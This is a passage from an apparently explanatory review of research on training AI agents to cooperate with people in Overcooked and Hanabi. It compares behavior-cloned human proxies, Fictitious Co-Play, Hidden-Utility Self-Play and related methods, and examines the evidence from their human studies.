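| Partners that require memory | 29% | 53% |
| Validation reward | 71.8 | 77.7 |

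The two models differ by only about 8% in average reward, but the planning-based model passes almost four times as many of the tests for unusual situations, as would be expected if cloning fails mainly in situations the recordings don't cover. A person would presumably do well on these tests, since the researchers kept only those with an obvious answer, so the clone is a poor substitute for a person in the situations where an agent most needs a sensible partner.

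None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65% on the tests, and changes in training often affected test scores and average reward differently. For example, starting training episodes from situations in the human recordings, instead of the usual starting position, generally made agents pass more tests. But their average reward stayed the same if they had trained with clones and fell if they had trained with planning-based models.

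Training with 20 clones instead of one improved both the test scores and the average reward. The 20 clones came from the same recordings and differed only in their random seeds, and the single clone was the best of its group, so even slight variation seems to help. But training with 20 planning-based models instead of one had no effect or made the agent worse. Knott and colleagues suspect that these models varied too much for the agent to learn to play with all of them, but they call the result surprising and did not settle its cause.

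The researchers also trained agents with a mixture of ten clones and ten planning-based models. These agents passed about as many tests as those trained with 20 clones but earned a higher validation reward, probably because the validation partners were also half clones and half planning-based models. The advantage in reward came entirely from one layout, Bottleneck, where only one player at a time can pass through a narrow corridor. An agent can therefore score higher on average because its validation partners resemble its training partners, without being better prepared for other partners.

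The unit tests cover only difficult situations that their designers imagined or noticed while watching and playing with trained agents. They leave out cases with more than one reasonable response, which make up much of coordination. The study also didn't check whether agents that pass more tests work better with people.

### What a proxy score can show

A proxy is useful for controlled comparisons. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022), a paper on building human models from less data, replaces the person with a simulation whose settings are known. It uses the simulation both to generate training data and to test the resulting agents, so differences in how real users adapt cannot affect the comparison. The results show whether one way of modeling a partner beats another for that particular simulated partner, which may not behave like a person.

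The usual Overcooked proxy is also made in much the same way as the clone used in training. The two clones are trained on different games, but the games share the same recruitment and speed of play, and the clones use the same 64 features and random-action rule. An agent that learns to work around some effect of that rule will meet the same effect in the test, so a proxy test tends to favor agents trained with clones over agents trained in other ways.

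Because the proxy never adapts, the test also cannot measure how well an agent that adapts during play works with a person who is adapting at the same time.

The amount of data has not grown much either. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* still relies on the 2019 recordings and assigns about 30% of them to the test clones, which amounts to five games per layout, or three in Forced Coordination. Three games include at most six people, and their single-player records total about 7,200 timesteps, much of which may be inactivity. Choosing a different three games for the test set could noticeably change the resulting partner.

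*Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* acknowledges that the quality and quantity of the recordings limit the clones, and adds a second test with skilled agents from several training methods. This test shows whether an agent can keep up with a skilled partner, which testing with a weak clone cannot show. But the skilled agents may overlap with the agent's training partners, a risk that Wang and colleagues see in cross-play.

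### Do proxies and people rank agents alike?

A proxy that gives the wrong scores is still useful if it ranks agents in the same order as tests with people do. In the 2019 study, the agent trained with a human model had the best overall result with both the proxy and people, which offers some support for using the proxy this way. The evidence is weak because the study compared only three agents, and an uninformative proxy would pick the same winner by chance one time in three.

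*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity* compared six methods with 73 people, and the method that ranked first with them had also ranked first with behavior-cloned partners. This agreement is stronger evidence with six methods than it would be with fewer. However, the average with clones covers all five original layouts, while the people played only Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, so a difference in the rest of the ranking could come from the layouts as easily as from the partners.

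Wang and colleagues tested the same training methods with several kinds of simulated partner and with people. They report that results with their own simulated partners, which receive extra rewards for particular habits, were consistent with the human tests. This is encouraging for simulation, although it comes from the team that designed the partners. It doesn't validate behavior-cloned partners, which Wang and colleagues consider too uniform to represent the people an agent will meet. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* likewise concludes that tests with learned human models are not enough to fully compare training methods.

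Some results from human studies have no counterpart in a proxy test. Kang and colleagues ask people to rate the collaboration on a seven-point scale, which a clone can't do because it has no opinions. They also count how often players block each other per delivery, which they could do with any partner.

### A larger dataset and a different remedy in Hanabi

Researchers working on the card game Hanabi had far more human data than those working on Overcooked. For *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from an online Hanabi community. The two-player games alone contain about 6.6 million moves, compared with roughly 36,000 single-player timesteps per Overcooked layout.

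Dizdarević and colleagues began with behavior cloning, but gave their network a memory of earlier play so that it could respond to what its partner had been doing. Even with this much data, the clones were fragile. A Hanabi team can score up to 25 points, but three mistakes end the game with zero. When the clones played with copies of themselves, the two-player versions scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player versions in 76% and 66%.

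The researchers then improved each clone through self-play while penalizing it for moving away from human habits. The quantity they minimized was

*L* = (1 − λ) · *L*_RL + λ · *D*_KL(π_BC ‖ π_HP),

where *L*_RL is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, π_BC is the original clone and π_HP is the proxy in training. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the proxy's action probabilities have moved from the clone's and equals zero when they are identical. The weight λ sets the balance between scoring well and staying close to the clone, and it ranged from 0.1 to 0.3 in the final proxies. All four of these proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.5% of games, and their average scores were 22.6 and 23.0 with two players and 20.9 and 21.2 with three.

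A higher score could simply mean that self-play had replaced human habits with its own, so Dizdarević and colleagues made several checks:

- **Playing with the original clones.** One three-player clone averaged 7.2 points with copies of itself and 18.9 when it joined two of the improved proxies. The proxies had evidently kept conventions that the clone could follow.
- **Predicting human moves.** The two-player proxies gave the highest probability to the person's actual move in 63% of cases from games held out of training. This was 3 and 8 percentage points lower than the clones, a modest loss for a large gain in reliability.
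- **Comparing habits.** In the two-player recordings, people gave a hint on 47% of the turns when they could. The two proxies did so on 45% and 48%. They also knew about as much as people did about the cards they played.
- **Removing the penalty.** With λ set to zero, a three-player agent that started from the same clone averaged only 6.9 points with two of the proxies. Self-play alone had not preserved the shared conventions.

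The prediction and habit checks provide the best evidence because they compare the proxies directly with human games, though the habit measures are broad averages that two quite different players could share. Playing well with the clones is less informative, since the proxies started as those clones and the penalty kept them similar.

Dizdarević and colleagues also protected the test from overfitting. They released only 3,079 of the games and kept the proxies on a server, where each registered team gets a single run of 1,000 games. By contrast, anyone can download the Overcooked recordings, so researchers can keep adjusting an agent until it suits a particular clone.

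The challenge also shows that an agent trained with a clone can score higher when the clone is trained on more human data. In two-player games, the agent averaged 19.4 points with the proxies when its clone was trained on the released games, and 22.6 when the clone was trained on the full dataset. In three-player games, the average rose from 11.9 to 18.8.

The same method would be harder to apply in Overcooked, because the penalty can only keep a proxy close to the clone it starts from, and three or five games reveal little about how people play. The Hanabi players had also learned a shared set of written conventions, which makes a stranger's moves easier to predict than in Overcooked, where players have no agreed conventions. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested their proxies with people, which they regard as the ultimate check.

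## Fictitious Co-Play (2021): good partners without human data

The 2019 study left open whether training with a cloned partner helps because the clone behaves like a person or because an erratic partner takes the agent into more situations. Strouse and colleagues at DeepMind built on the second idea. They argued that an agent will cope with unfamiliar partners if its training partners vary enough, and that reinforcement learning can produce those training partners without recordings of people.

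Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) is named after fictitious self-play, a technique for competitive games in which an agent trains against past versions of its opponents so that it doesn't keep learning to beat one strategy and forgetting how to beat another.

### Two ways in which partners differ

Cooks differ in convention and skill. A good partner should switch conventions if the other cook clearly prefers a different one, and should be useful to both experts and beginners. FCP supplies both kinds of variety in two stages.

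In the first stage, Strouse and colleagues trained 32 agents separately in self-play, each for a billion timesteps. The agents differed only in their random seed. The researchers saved a copy, or checkpoint, of each agent every ten million timesteps. To form a set of 96 partners, they kept three of each agent's hundred checkpoints: the untrained network, the finished agent, and the checkpoint that came closest to earning half of the finished agent's reward.

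In the second stage, they froze all 96 and trained one new agent with them, drawing a partner at random for each episode. If πᵢₖ is checkpoint *k* of self-play agent *i*, the new agent looks for the policy π that maximizes

(1/96) Σᵢ Σₖ *J*(π, πᵢₖ),

which is its average return over the whole population. Because the target is an average, an agent can do badly with a few unusual partners and still score well.

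The seeds produce different conventions because they set each network's starting weights. Suppose one untrained network steps clockwise around Coordination Ring slightly more often than counterclockwise. Its copy has the same tendency, so clockwise trips succeed more often, and training strengthens the habit. A different seed may lead to the opposite habit. But changing the seed cannot produce a convention that self-play never reaches. Wang and colleagues also later found that agents from new seeds can closely resemble one another.

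The checkpoints differ in skill. An untrained network acts more or less at random, so the new agent has to do all the cooking and find its way around the partner. A half-trained partner helps, but slowly and with mistakes. Saving these earlier versions requires no extra training in the first stage, since every agent passes through them anyway.

Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent adapts. In population play, which Strouse and colleagues used as a baseline, 32 agents learn together in random pairs. An agent that circles Coordination Ring in the opposite direction from most of the others keeps colliding and losing reward, so training pushes it towards the majority's direction, and the population loses variety. FCP's first-stage agents train separately from one another, so they are under no pressure to adopt the same conventions.

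The new agent's network also has a memory of earlier timesteps, which the 2019 agents lacked, so it can respond to what its partner has done so far in the episode. Strouse and colleagues gave the same memory to the other reinforcement-learning agents in their comparison, but self-play does little to teach an agent to infer its partner's behavior from memory, because the partner is always a copy of itself.

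FCP replaces human data with computation. Its 32 self-play agents trained for 32 billion timesteps in total, or about 200 years of play at the speed people later played the game. The human recordings for all five layouts last about 100 minutes at that speed.

### Tests with simulated partners

Strouse and colleagues compared FCP with three baselines: self-play, population play and an agent trained with a behavior-cloned human model. They used the five original layouts, with tomatoes in place of onions, and counted deliveries in episodes of 540 timesteps. Each agent played with three groups of partners that it had not trained with:

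- a human proxy, cloned from the half of the recordings that the human-model-trained agent had not used;
- 60 self-play agents that differed in seed, network design and amount of training;
- five untrained networks.

FCP had the highest score with every group in every layout. The result with the human proxy is the most informative, because the human-model-trained agent had trained with a very similar clone and FCP had never trained with one. The other two groups resemble FCP's training partners. A third of those partners were untrained networks, so Strouse and colleagues were less surprised by FCP's success with such partners than by how badly the other agents did.

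They then changed the population to find out which kind of variety mattered. One version of FCP trained only with the 32 finished agents. Another kept the checkpoints and also varied the network designs, so some partners had no memory and some had much smaller networks. A third had the varied designs but no checkpoints. The table gives average deliveries per episode.

| Test partner | FCP | Without checkpoints | With varied designs | Varied designs, without checkpoints |
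|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human proxy | 10.6 | 4.7 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Untrained networks | 8.6 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 3.2 |

Without checkpoints, FCP makes fewer than half as many deliveries with the human proxy, and averages only one with untrained networks. One cook can make and serve soup alone in four of the five layouts, so the agent presumably does badly with untrained partners because it has learned to rely on a competent one.

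Removing the checkpoints also cuts the population from 96 partners to 32, but a separate experiment makes it unlikely that the smaller population explains the drop. FCP trained with only 12 partners of mixed ability (four self-play agents and their checkpoints) still made 8.4 deliveries with the human proxy, far more than it made after training with 32 experts. Deliveries rose to 9.1 with eight self-play agents, 10.2 with 16 and 10.6 with 32, then stayed at about that level with 64 and 128.

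This supports the rival explanation of the 2019 result. Although unfinished self-play agents contain no information about people, training with them still prepares an agent for a partner cloned from human play. The experiment removed the untrained and half-trained partners together, so it does not show which helped more. It also does not show whether the benefit came from learning to help a weak partner or from seeing more of the kitchen's possible states.

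### The study with people

For the human study, Strouse and colleagues recruited 114 people in the United States through Prolific, an online service for finding research participants. Each read the instructions, practised alone, and then played 20 one-minute episodes, four on each layout, with a different agent in each of the four. After every two episodes, participants rated on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned ten cents for every soup served, and the average bonus was $6.74, which works out to between three and four soups a minute per pair.

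Every participant played with agents from every training method (a within-participant design), so a skilled player raised the scores of all the methods. The order of layouts and agents was random, which kept practice from favoring any method. The analysis also accounted for the tendency of games by the same person to be alike, which the 2019 analysis apparently did not do. People can still carry habits from one partner to the next, and random ordering spreads that effect across the agents without removing it.

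FCP made the most deliveries with people on average, and on each layout it did about as well as every baseline or better. The table gives the test statistics for FCP against each other agent.

| FCP compared with | Deliveries | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | t = 12.3, p < .001 | t = 4.9, p < .001 |
| Population play | t = 8.2, p < .001 | t = 2.5, p = .011 |
| Human-model-trained agent | t = 7.8, p < .001 | t = 2.0, p = .047 |
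| FCP without checkpoints | t = 14.4, p < .001 | t = 3.0, p = .003 |

The difference in deliveries is clear in every row, but the difference in preference is less clear, especially against the human-model-trained agent. Strouse and colleagues describe a correction for multiple comparisons in their analysis of the baselines' deliveries but not in their analysis of preferences. A simple correction for four comparisons would require p to be below .0125, and .047 is well above that. In Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, participants sometimes preferred other agents to FCP. The abstract's claim of a "strong subjective preference" over all baselines fairly describes the comparison with self-play but overstates the one with the human-model-trained agent.

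The human-model-trained agent outscored the self-play agent (t = 4.5, p < .001), which replicates the main 2019 finding with new participants and a new version of the game. Its number of deliveries did not differ significantly from the population-play agent's, but people preferred it (t = 3.1, p = .003). Participants evidently cared about something in their partner's behavior besides the number of soups delivered.

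### Movement and choice of pot

To look for reasons behind the scores, Strouse and colleagues examined how the agents and people moved. They present this analysis as exploratory.

They first measured how much of each episode a player spent moving, reasoning that an agent that moves more probably gets stuck less. FCP moved in 35% of timesteps, more than any other agent, and it led in every layout except Forced Coordination, where the players cannot block each other. People rarely moved. An agent that has only played with experts is not used to a partner who mostly stands still, which may be why the self-play and population-play agents had trouble getting past people. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others got stuck, but did not identify the agents.

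Movement is an indirect measure, since an agent that wanders also moves a lot. Counting blocked moves, as Kang and colleagues later did, would have been more direct.

The second measure, used in layouts with two pots, was the difference between each pot's share of a player's pot use. It is 0 for a player who uses both equally and 1 for a player who uses only one. People averaged 0.14 and FCP 0.11, so FCP used its more frequent pot about 55.5% of the time. All the other agents used one pot much more than the other, as the 2019 self-play agents did in Asymmetric Advantages.

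An even split is consistent with an agent that goes to whichever pot the person has left free, but an agent that chose pots at random would also average an even split. The higher delivery count makes it more plausible that the agent was adapting to the person.

### Is human data unnecessary?

The human study is good evidence that the FCP agent is a better partner than the agent Strouse and colleagues trained with a human model. Whether it shows that human data is unnecessary depends on how well that second agent represents what can be achieved with human data.

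Its training partner learned from very few recordings. Strouse and colleagues had five games between people for each layout, a small number they attribute to limits on data collection, while Carroll and colleagues had between 12 and 17. An appendix by Strouse and colleagues compares their 12,000 timesteps per layout with 18,000 in the 2019 study, but the two figures count different things. The 18,000 is what each clone received after the data was split with the human proxy. The 12,000 is the total before a similar split, from five games of 1,200 timesteps with two players each, so each clone received only 6,000. The reported training settings confirm this, since 32,000 updates with 256 examples each, over 273 passes through the data, imply about 30,000 examples for all five layouts, or 6,000 per layout. Each clone therefore had about a third as much data as in 2019, rather than the two thirds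 that the appendix figures suggest.

Strouse and colleagues noticed no difference in how well their clones performed. They used a larger network and found they didn't need the 2019 rule that makes a stuck clone act at random. But they stopped training each clone when its score with a copy of itself peaked, and a clone can score well without covering the range of things people do.

The training schedule may have been another handicap. Carroll and colleagues used an early self-play stage to stop the agent from leaving the work to the clone, but Strouse and colleagues don't mention one.

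The other differences between the studies affect all the agents alike, so they do not obviously favor FCP. But they mean that FCP beat a new implementation of the 2019 method, not the original agents.

| | Carroll and colleagues | Strouse and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded games per layout | 12–17 | 5 |
| Examples per clone and layout | About 18,000 | About 6,000 |
| What the learning agent receives | Grids describing the whole kitchen | A picture of the 7 × 7 squares around it |
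| Learning algorithm | PPO | V-MPO |
| Memory of earlier timesteps | No | Yes |
| Scope of each agent | One layout | All five layouts |
| Agents trained together in the population baseline | 3 | 32 |
| Speed of the game with people | 6.7 timesteps a second | 5 timesteps a second |

Strouse and colleagues rebuilt the game in different software and say that their version was probably not a perfect copy. The slower speed may also have made the game easier for people because they had more time to react to their partner.

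A larger problem is that the main comparison changes both the variety of training partners and their resemblance to people. The human-model-trained agent practised with one partner that imitated people, while FCP practised with 96 that did not. If FCP wins, variety helps more than one clone's resemblance to people, but a varied set of humanlike partners might do better than either. Carroll and colleagues had already proposed adding several human models to a training population, and thought that the models need not be accurate as long as they jointly covered the range of human behavior. Strouse and colleagues cite Knott and colleagues' finding that training with several clones helps, suggest combining the strengths of both approaches, and note that nobody had yet tested training with several clones by pairing the resulting agents with people. Liang and colleagues later used human data to create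 varied partners.

Population play gives the claim some independent support. With 32 agents instead of the three used in 2019, it did significantly better than self-play, and with people it delivered about as many soups as the agent trained with a human model. Strouse and colleagues suggest that the population of three had probably lost its variety, and cite earlier work finding that populations of ten or fewer give less reliable results. This weakens the argument Carroll and colleagues made against the rival explanation using their small population, but not their argument from the planner's failures.

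Human data also played a small part in the design of FCP. Strouse and colleagues used simulated partners, including the human proxy, to decide which agents to test with people, and they settled on 32 self-play agents after seeing that scores with the proxy had leveled off. FCP did not train on human recordings, so the title is accurate, but somebody applying the method to a new task without human data would have to choose the population size some other way.

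Shah, a co-author of the 2019 study, discussed the result in his *Alignment Newsletter*. He contrasts training an agent for the partners it will meet with training it to cope with so many kinds of partners that people are covered too. He accepts that FCP did better with people, but doesn't think this settles which approach is stronger. At least in theory, an agent trained with a human model could learn quirks of human play that FCP cannot, and use them to work faster. For example, it might learn where people tend to pause and plan its route accordingly. He suggests training broadly first and then adjusting the agent to the intended partners, which would again require human data.

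### A larger game and a different goal

Strouse and colleagues tested FCP in one game, and they expect that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population to represent enough strategies. They also chose the sources of variety by hand, which takes time and lets their assumptions shape the population. They suggest automating this step, for instance by rewarding partners for behaving differently from each other, an idea that researchers developed in later population methods.

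Population size could become a problem in a game like Hanabi. Coordination Ring has two directions of travel, and a few seeds will probably cover both. But a hint in Hanabi can stand for many different instructions, so independent training runs could produce many conventions without ever producing the ones people use. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, still relied on recorded human games to train Hanabi agents that coordinated well with people. They first improved a cloned model so that it covered a range of skill levels, and then trained an agent as a best response to it while keeping the agent's own play humanlike.

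FCP also needs a known and fixed reward. All the partners in its population are trained on the same reward, so they differ in how they cook and how well, but they share the goal of making more deliveries. Strouse and colleagues warn that the method may produce poor partners if the reward poorly matches how people approach the task. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* describes a case where an FCP agent spoils the plan of a person who wants to make tomato soup when onion soup is more efficient.

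## Modeling people's preferences and biases

Distant Tomato is a kitchen with two soups, one made from three onions and the other from three tomatoes. Each is worth 20 points, and a soup that mixes the ingredients is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks faster, but the tomatoes are so far away that making onion soup scores more per episode. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues trained an FCP agent in this kitchen, and all its training partners settled on onion soup. When a person started a tomato soup, the agent added onions and ruined it. With a scripted partner that kept putting tomatoes in the pot, the agent averaged 16 points per episode, less than the value of one soup.

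The agent had never practised with a cook who kept choosing tomatoes.

### Low skill or a different goal

A beginner who wants a high score may take a longer route than necessary, pause to think, or drop a tomato into a pot of onions by mistake. FCP's half-trained partners resemble this beginner. An experienced player who likes tomato soup may do every step efficiently and still score less than they would with onions. The beginner needs a partner who keeps making onion soup and makes up for mistakes, while the experienced player needs one who fetches another tomato.

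One tomato in a pot doesn't reveal which kind of player put it there, and watching for longer may not settle the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function *R*, which represents their goals, and a planner *p*, which turns those goals into a policy π. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner satisfies

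*p*(*R*) = π.

A cook who always makes tomato soup may want it and plan well, or may want to avoid it and plan as badly as possible. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the goal and the planner gives one that is about as simple. Anyone who models people must therefore assume something about their skill or their goals.

### Hidden-Utility Self-Play

Yu and colleagues assume that people play competently but may have goals of their own. In their method, Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP), each simulated person has a private reward:

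*R*_w(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ φⱼ(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂).

Here φⱼ records whether game event *j* happens when the players take actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ in state *s*, and *w*ⱼ is the number of points the simulated person gets for it. Events include taking an onion from the dispenser, putting an ingredient in a pot and delivering a soup. The official reward for a soup is also included, with a weight of 0 or 1, so some simulated people get nothing for the team's score.

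Suppose a simulated person gets the official 20 points for each soup, plus invented weights of 10 points for each tomato they put in a pot and −10 for each onion. Suppose too that this person fills all the pots, with three ingredients per soup, and that the pair has time for ten onion soups or eight tomato soups. Each onion soup is worth 20 − 30 = −10 points to this person, and each tomato soup is worth 20 + 30 = 50. Ten onion soups would give them −100 points and eight tomato soups 400, although the official score would be 200 for the onion soups and 160 for the tomato soups. Reinforcement learning would therefore push this simulated person towards tomato soup.

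The training has five steps:

1. **Sample the weights.** Yu and colleagues draw 36 sets of weights at random from short lists of values. In the onion-only layouts, for example, the weight for putting an onion in a pot is −10, 0 or 10.
2. **Train each biased partner with a companion.** The biased partner learns to maximize its private reward, and the companion learns to maximize the official reward without seeing the private one. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing its own policy alone.
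3. **Select a varied subset.** Different weights often produce the same behavior. The researchers count how often each event happens in each partner's games, start with one random partner, and repeatedly add the one whose counts differ most from those already chosen. They keep 18.
4. **Add partners that pursue the score.** Another 18 come from Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), a variant of FCP with a bonus for variety in the population. These are six agents, each saved at three stages of training.
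5. **Train the final agent.** It practises with all 36 partners, has a memory of earlier timesteps, and maximizes the official reward.

To compare partners *i* and *k* in the third step, the researchers use

*d*(*i*, *k*) = Σⱼ *c*ⱼ |*E*ⱼ(*i*) − *E*ⱼ(*k*)|,

where *E*ⱼ is the average number of times event *j* happens in an episode, and *c*ⱼ keeps frequent events from dominating the sum. The selection matters. When the researchers kept all 36 biased partners, the final agent's average with the human proxy in Counter Circuit fell from 107 to 84, even though the population had grown to 54.

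Because the final agent maximizes the official reward, it accommodates a preference only when doing so earns points. It learns to help with a tomato soup because the finished soup earns 20 points and a mixed one earns none. It would have no reason to help a person who wanted something the game doesn't reward, such as a tidy counter.

### Results with simulated partners

Yu and colleagues compared HSP with FCP, MEP and TrajDiv, a method that trains partners to produce different sequences of play. Every population had 36 partners. The human proxies came from the 2019 study and could play only layouts where onions were the sole ingredient, so this test covered three kitchens. HSP had the highest average in Asymmetric Advantages, at 259 points against 248 for MEP. HSP and MEP were within three points of each other in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit.

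The difference was far larger with the scripted tomato cook in Distant Tomato, where HSP averaged 278 points and no other method averaged more than 23. The script was not one of HSP's training partners, but Yu and colleagues had prepared for this kind of preference by making the random search lean towards tomatoes. The possible weights for picking up a tomato were 0, 10 and 20, while those for an onion were −5, 0 and 5.

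The final agents in this layout also trained with bonuses for fetching a tomato when a pot held only tomatoes and for adding it correctly. These bonuses shrank by half during training, while those in the other layouts disappeared. The other methods apparently used the same bonuses, but their agents could seldom earn them because their partners rarely started a tomato soup. The result therefore reflects both the biased partners and the bonuses.

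### Results with people

For the human study, the researchers recruited 60 volunteers aged 18 to 30 and assigned 12 to each layout. More than 90% had never played *Overcooked*. Participants first played freely with all four agents and ranked them by how helpful they were. They then played 24 games aiming for the highest score, three with each agent from each starting position. The researchers slowed the agents to roughly human speed because people in earlier trials disliked partners that were so fast they left them little to do. The table gives average scores from the 24 games, combining the two starting positions.

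| Layout | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 330 | 327 | 324 | 327 |
| Coordination Ring | 183 | 188 | 181 | 187 |
| Counter Circuit | 123 | 136 | 109 | 157 |
| Distant Tomato | 336 | 328 | 322 | 319 |
| Many Orders | 317 | 321 | 324 | 383 |

HSP leads clearly in Counter Circuit, by about one soup per game, and in Many Orders, a new layout with three pots and three recipes. The Asymmetric Advantages results are less certain because the paper lists identical averages and standard deviations for HSP and TrajDiv in one position, probably through a copying error.

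In Distant Tomato, the layout that motivated the method, HSP has the lowest average score, but the differences are small compared with the variation between games (standard deviations of 59 to 82 points). People who want a high score have good reason to make onion soup, and all four agents can help with that. HSP did handle tomatoes better. It correctly added an average of 1.4 tomatoes per game to pots that already held some, while the other agents never did. It also added a wrong ingredient to such pots about half as often (0.21 times per game, compared with 0.37 to 0.41 for the others).

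HSP's gains in the other two layouts don't seem to depend on unusual goals. In Counter Circuit, it passed onions across the central table more often than the other agents did. In Many Orders, it collected 5.6 soups per game from the middle pot, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for the others. Both are efficient ways to play. A simulated person rewarded for picking up onions but penalised for putting them in pots might leave them on counters, and an agent that practised with such a partner could learn to use them. HSP may therefore help partly because its simulated partners create a wider range of situations, whether or not real people share their preferences.

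Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own human study of five methods, where HSP ranked first in Counter Circuit and third in Coordination Ring.

After free play, participants preferred HSP in every layout except Coordination Ring, where they ranked MEP higher. Participants in Distant Tomato generally called HSP the best partner, even though it earned them no extra points in the second stage. They could cook whatever they liked during free play, so the rankings reflected a kind of help that hardly mattered once everyone was trying to score. But only 12 people ranked the agents in each layout.

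### Starting a human model from competent play

Other researchers still treated the official score as people's goal and tried to learn more from scarce human data. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan assumed that people act closer to optimally than to randomly. A behavior-cloned network normally begins with random weights, so it has to learn from the recordings both how to make soup and how people depart from the best play. They instead trained a self-play agent in randomly generated kitchens and started cloning from its weights, so the network needed the recordings only to learn how people differ from a strong player. In one version, they trained only the last layer on the human data and froze the rest.

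They tested the idea with simulated recordings of one game in each of 40 kitchens, a total of 32,000 timesteps, or about 800 per kitchen. Knott and colleagues used roughly 24,000 for a single kitchen. In five test kitchens, a clone that started from random weights never delivered a soup when it played with a copy of itself. Clones that started from the self-play weights did deliver soups, and their scores were much closer to those of the simulated person.

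However, neither the clone that started from self-play nor the version with frozen layers made better predictions than the ordinary clone. Their average cross-entropy losses were 1.70 and 1.61, compared with 1.60 for the ordinary clone. The ordinary clone kept its loss low by giving too much probability to "wait", the simulated person's most common action.

Yang and colleagues describe the method as vastly more data-efficient, but in this many-kitchen test they compared the clones at only one amount of data. The result shows that the prior can turn a useless clone into a working one, but it doesn't show how many recordings the prior replaces. The ordinary clone also received a full grid description of the kitchen instead of the hand-designed features that helped the 2019 clones learn from little data. Such features would be hard to design for so many kitchens.

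Agents trained with the improved clones scored highest with the simulated person in almost all the test kitchens, though sometimes only by a little. Agents trained with the ordinary clone did worse than self-play agents, so training with a poor human model can be worse than training without one.

The simulated person fit the assumption unusually well. It chose the most efficient next task, planned a route, and waited with a probability of 0.5 at each timestep. Preliminary tests with two other simulated people, who also made mistakes in moving and choosing tasks, gave similar results. The researchers did not test the method with real people, or with anyone whose goal differed from the official score.

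Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, use the same broad assumption to model habits. A common model of imperfect people, Boltzmann rationality, makes better actions more likely but treats each departure from the best action as a fresh accident. If a commuter takes the longer of two routes four days running, the model still predicts the shorter one on the fifth. Laidlaw and Dragan instead assign a probability to each whole policy:

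*P*(π) ∝ exp(β *J*(π)),

where *J*(π) is the policy's expected return and β determines how strongly the model favors high-scoring policies. Before seeing the person play, the model considers many reasonably good policies. Each observed action then raises the probability of the policies that fit it, so a repeated habit soon becomes the prediction.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on the 2019 human recordings from Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination. It adapted to each person during a single game of less than three minutes, and predicted their actions nearly as well as a behavior-cloning model trained on other people's games. The self-play and Boltzmann-rational models did no better than chance. Agents trained with the new model also outscored those trained with Boltzmann rationality, but only in tests with a human proxy made by behavior cloning. Giving the agents a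 memory of the partner's earlier actions made little difference, which is surprising for a method built around persistent habits. Laidlaw and Dragan suggest that agents with memory may be harder to train.

### Hand-picked events or scarce recordings

The table shows what each kind of simulated person represents.

| Simulated person | Goal | Why it misses the best score |
|---|---|---|
| FCP's partners | Official score | Some have not finished training |
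| HSP's biased partners | Private reward | They pursue something else |
| Behavior-cloned model | None specified | It copies people's actions, whatever the reason for them |
| Clone with an optimal behavior prior | Official score as the starting point | It learns people's departures from strong play |
| Boltzmann policy distribution | Official score | It has consistent habits |

HSP needs no recordings, but its designers must guess which events people care about. Yu and colleagues prove that for any fixed policy, some private reward makes that policy part of an equilibrium. In the proof, the reward can take a different value for every action in every situation. In practice, the team used six weights in the onion-only layouts, which gave 216 possible combinations, and eleven in Distant Tomato, which gave almost 35,000. They sampled 36 combinations in each layout.

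The events don't record standing still, which makes up more than half of the human data, or the direction a player walks around Coordination Ring. The proof also doesn't cover people who change their behavior as they get to know a partner. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that designers can't easily list every event that matters.

Researchers now test agents with event-based partners too, so an omission can carry over into testing. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tests its agents with such partners, and *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) takes its Overcooked events directly from Wang and colleagues, with at most three preferences per partner. If the training and test partners are built from the same list, an agent's failure to handle a habit missing from that list won't lower its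 score.

Recordings can capture habits that nobody thought to list, but only if the recorded players had them. The 2019 games contain no tomatoes, so no model could learn a preference for tomato soup from them. Even with new recordings, a clone that starts from a self-play agent trained to make onion soup would need data from enough tomato cooks to overcome its bias toward onions. Yu and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using human data to estimate which private rewards are common. The estimates would still depend on an assumption about skill, since a few misplaced tomatoes could come from a beginner or from someone who likes tomato soup.

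## Generated training partners

FCP and HSP each train an agent with a fixed set of partners, which can leave out some of the ways people play. Liang and colleagues instead trained a model on recorded games from an existing population of agents, from people, or from both, and used it to generate new partners. They call the method GAMMA (Generative Agent Modeling for Multi-agent Adaptation).

### How GAMMA turns games into partners

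GAMMA uses a variational autoencoder, which consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a recorded game and summarizes one player's style as a vector *z* of 16 numbers. The decoder predicts the player's next action from *z* and the player's history so far. The numbers have no preassigned meanings. In Coordination Ring, they might come to distinguish players who walk clockwise from those who walk counterclockwise, because a player's direction helps predict their next move.

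Training maximizes

*L*(θ, φ) = E[ Σₜ log *p*_θ(*a*ₜ | *z*, *h*ₜ) ] − β · *D*_KL(*q*_φ(*z* | τ) ‖ *N*(0, *I*)),

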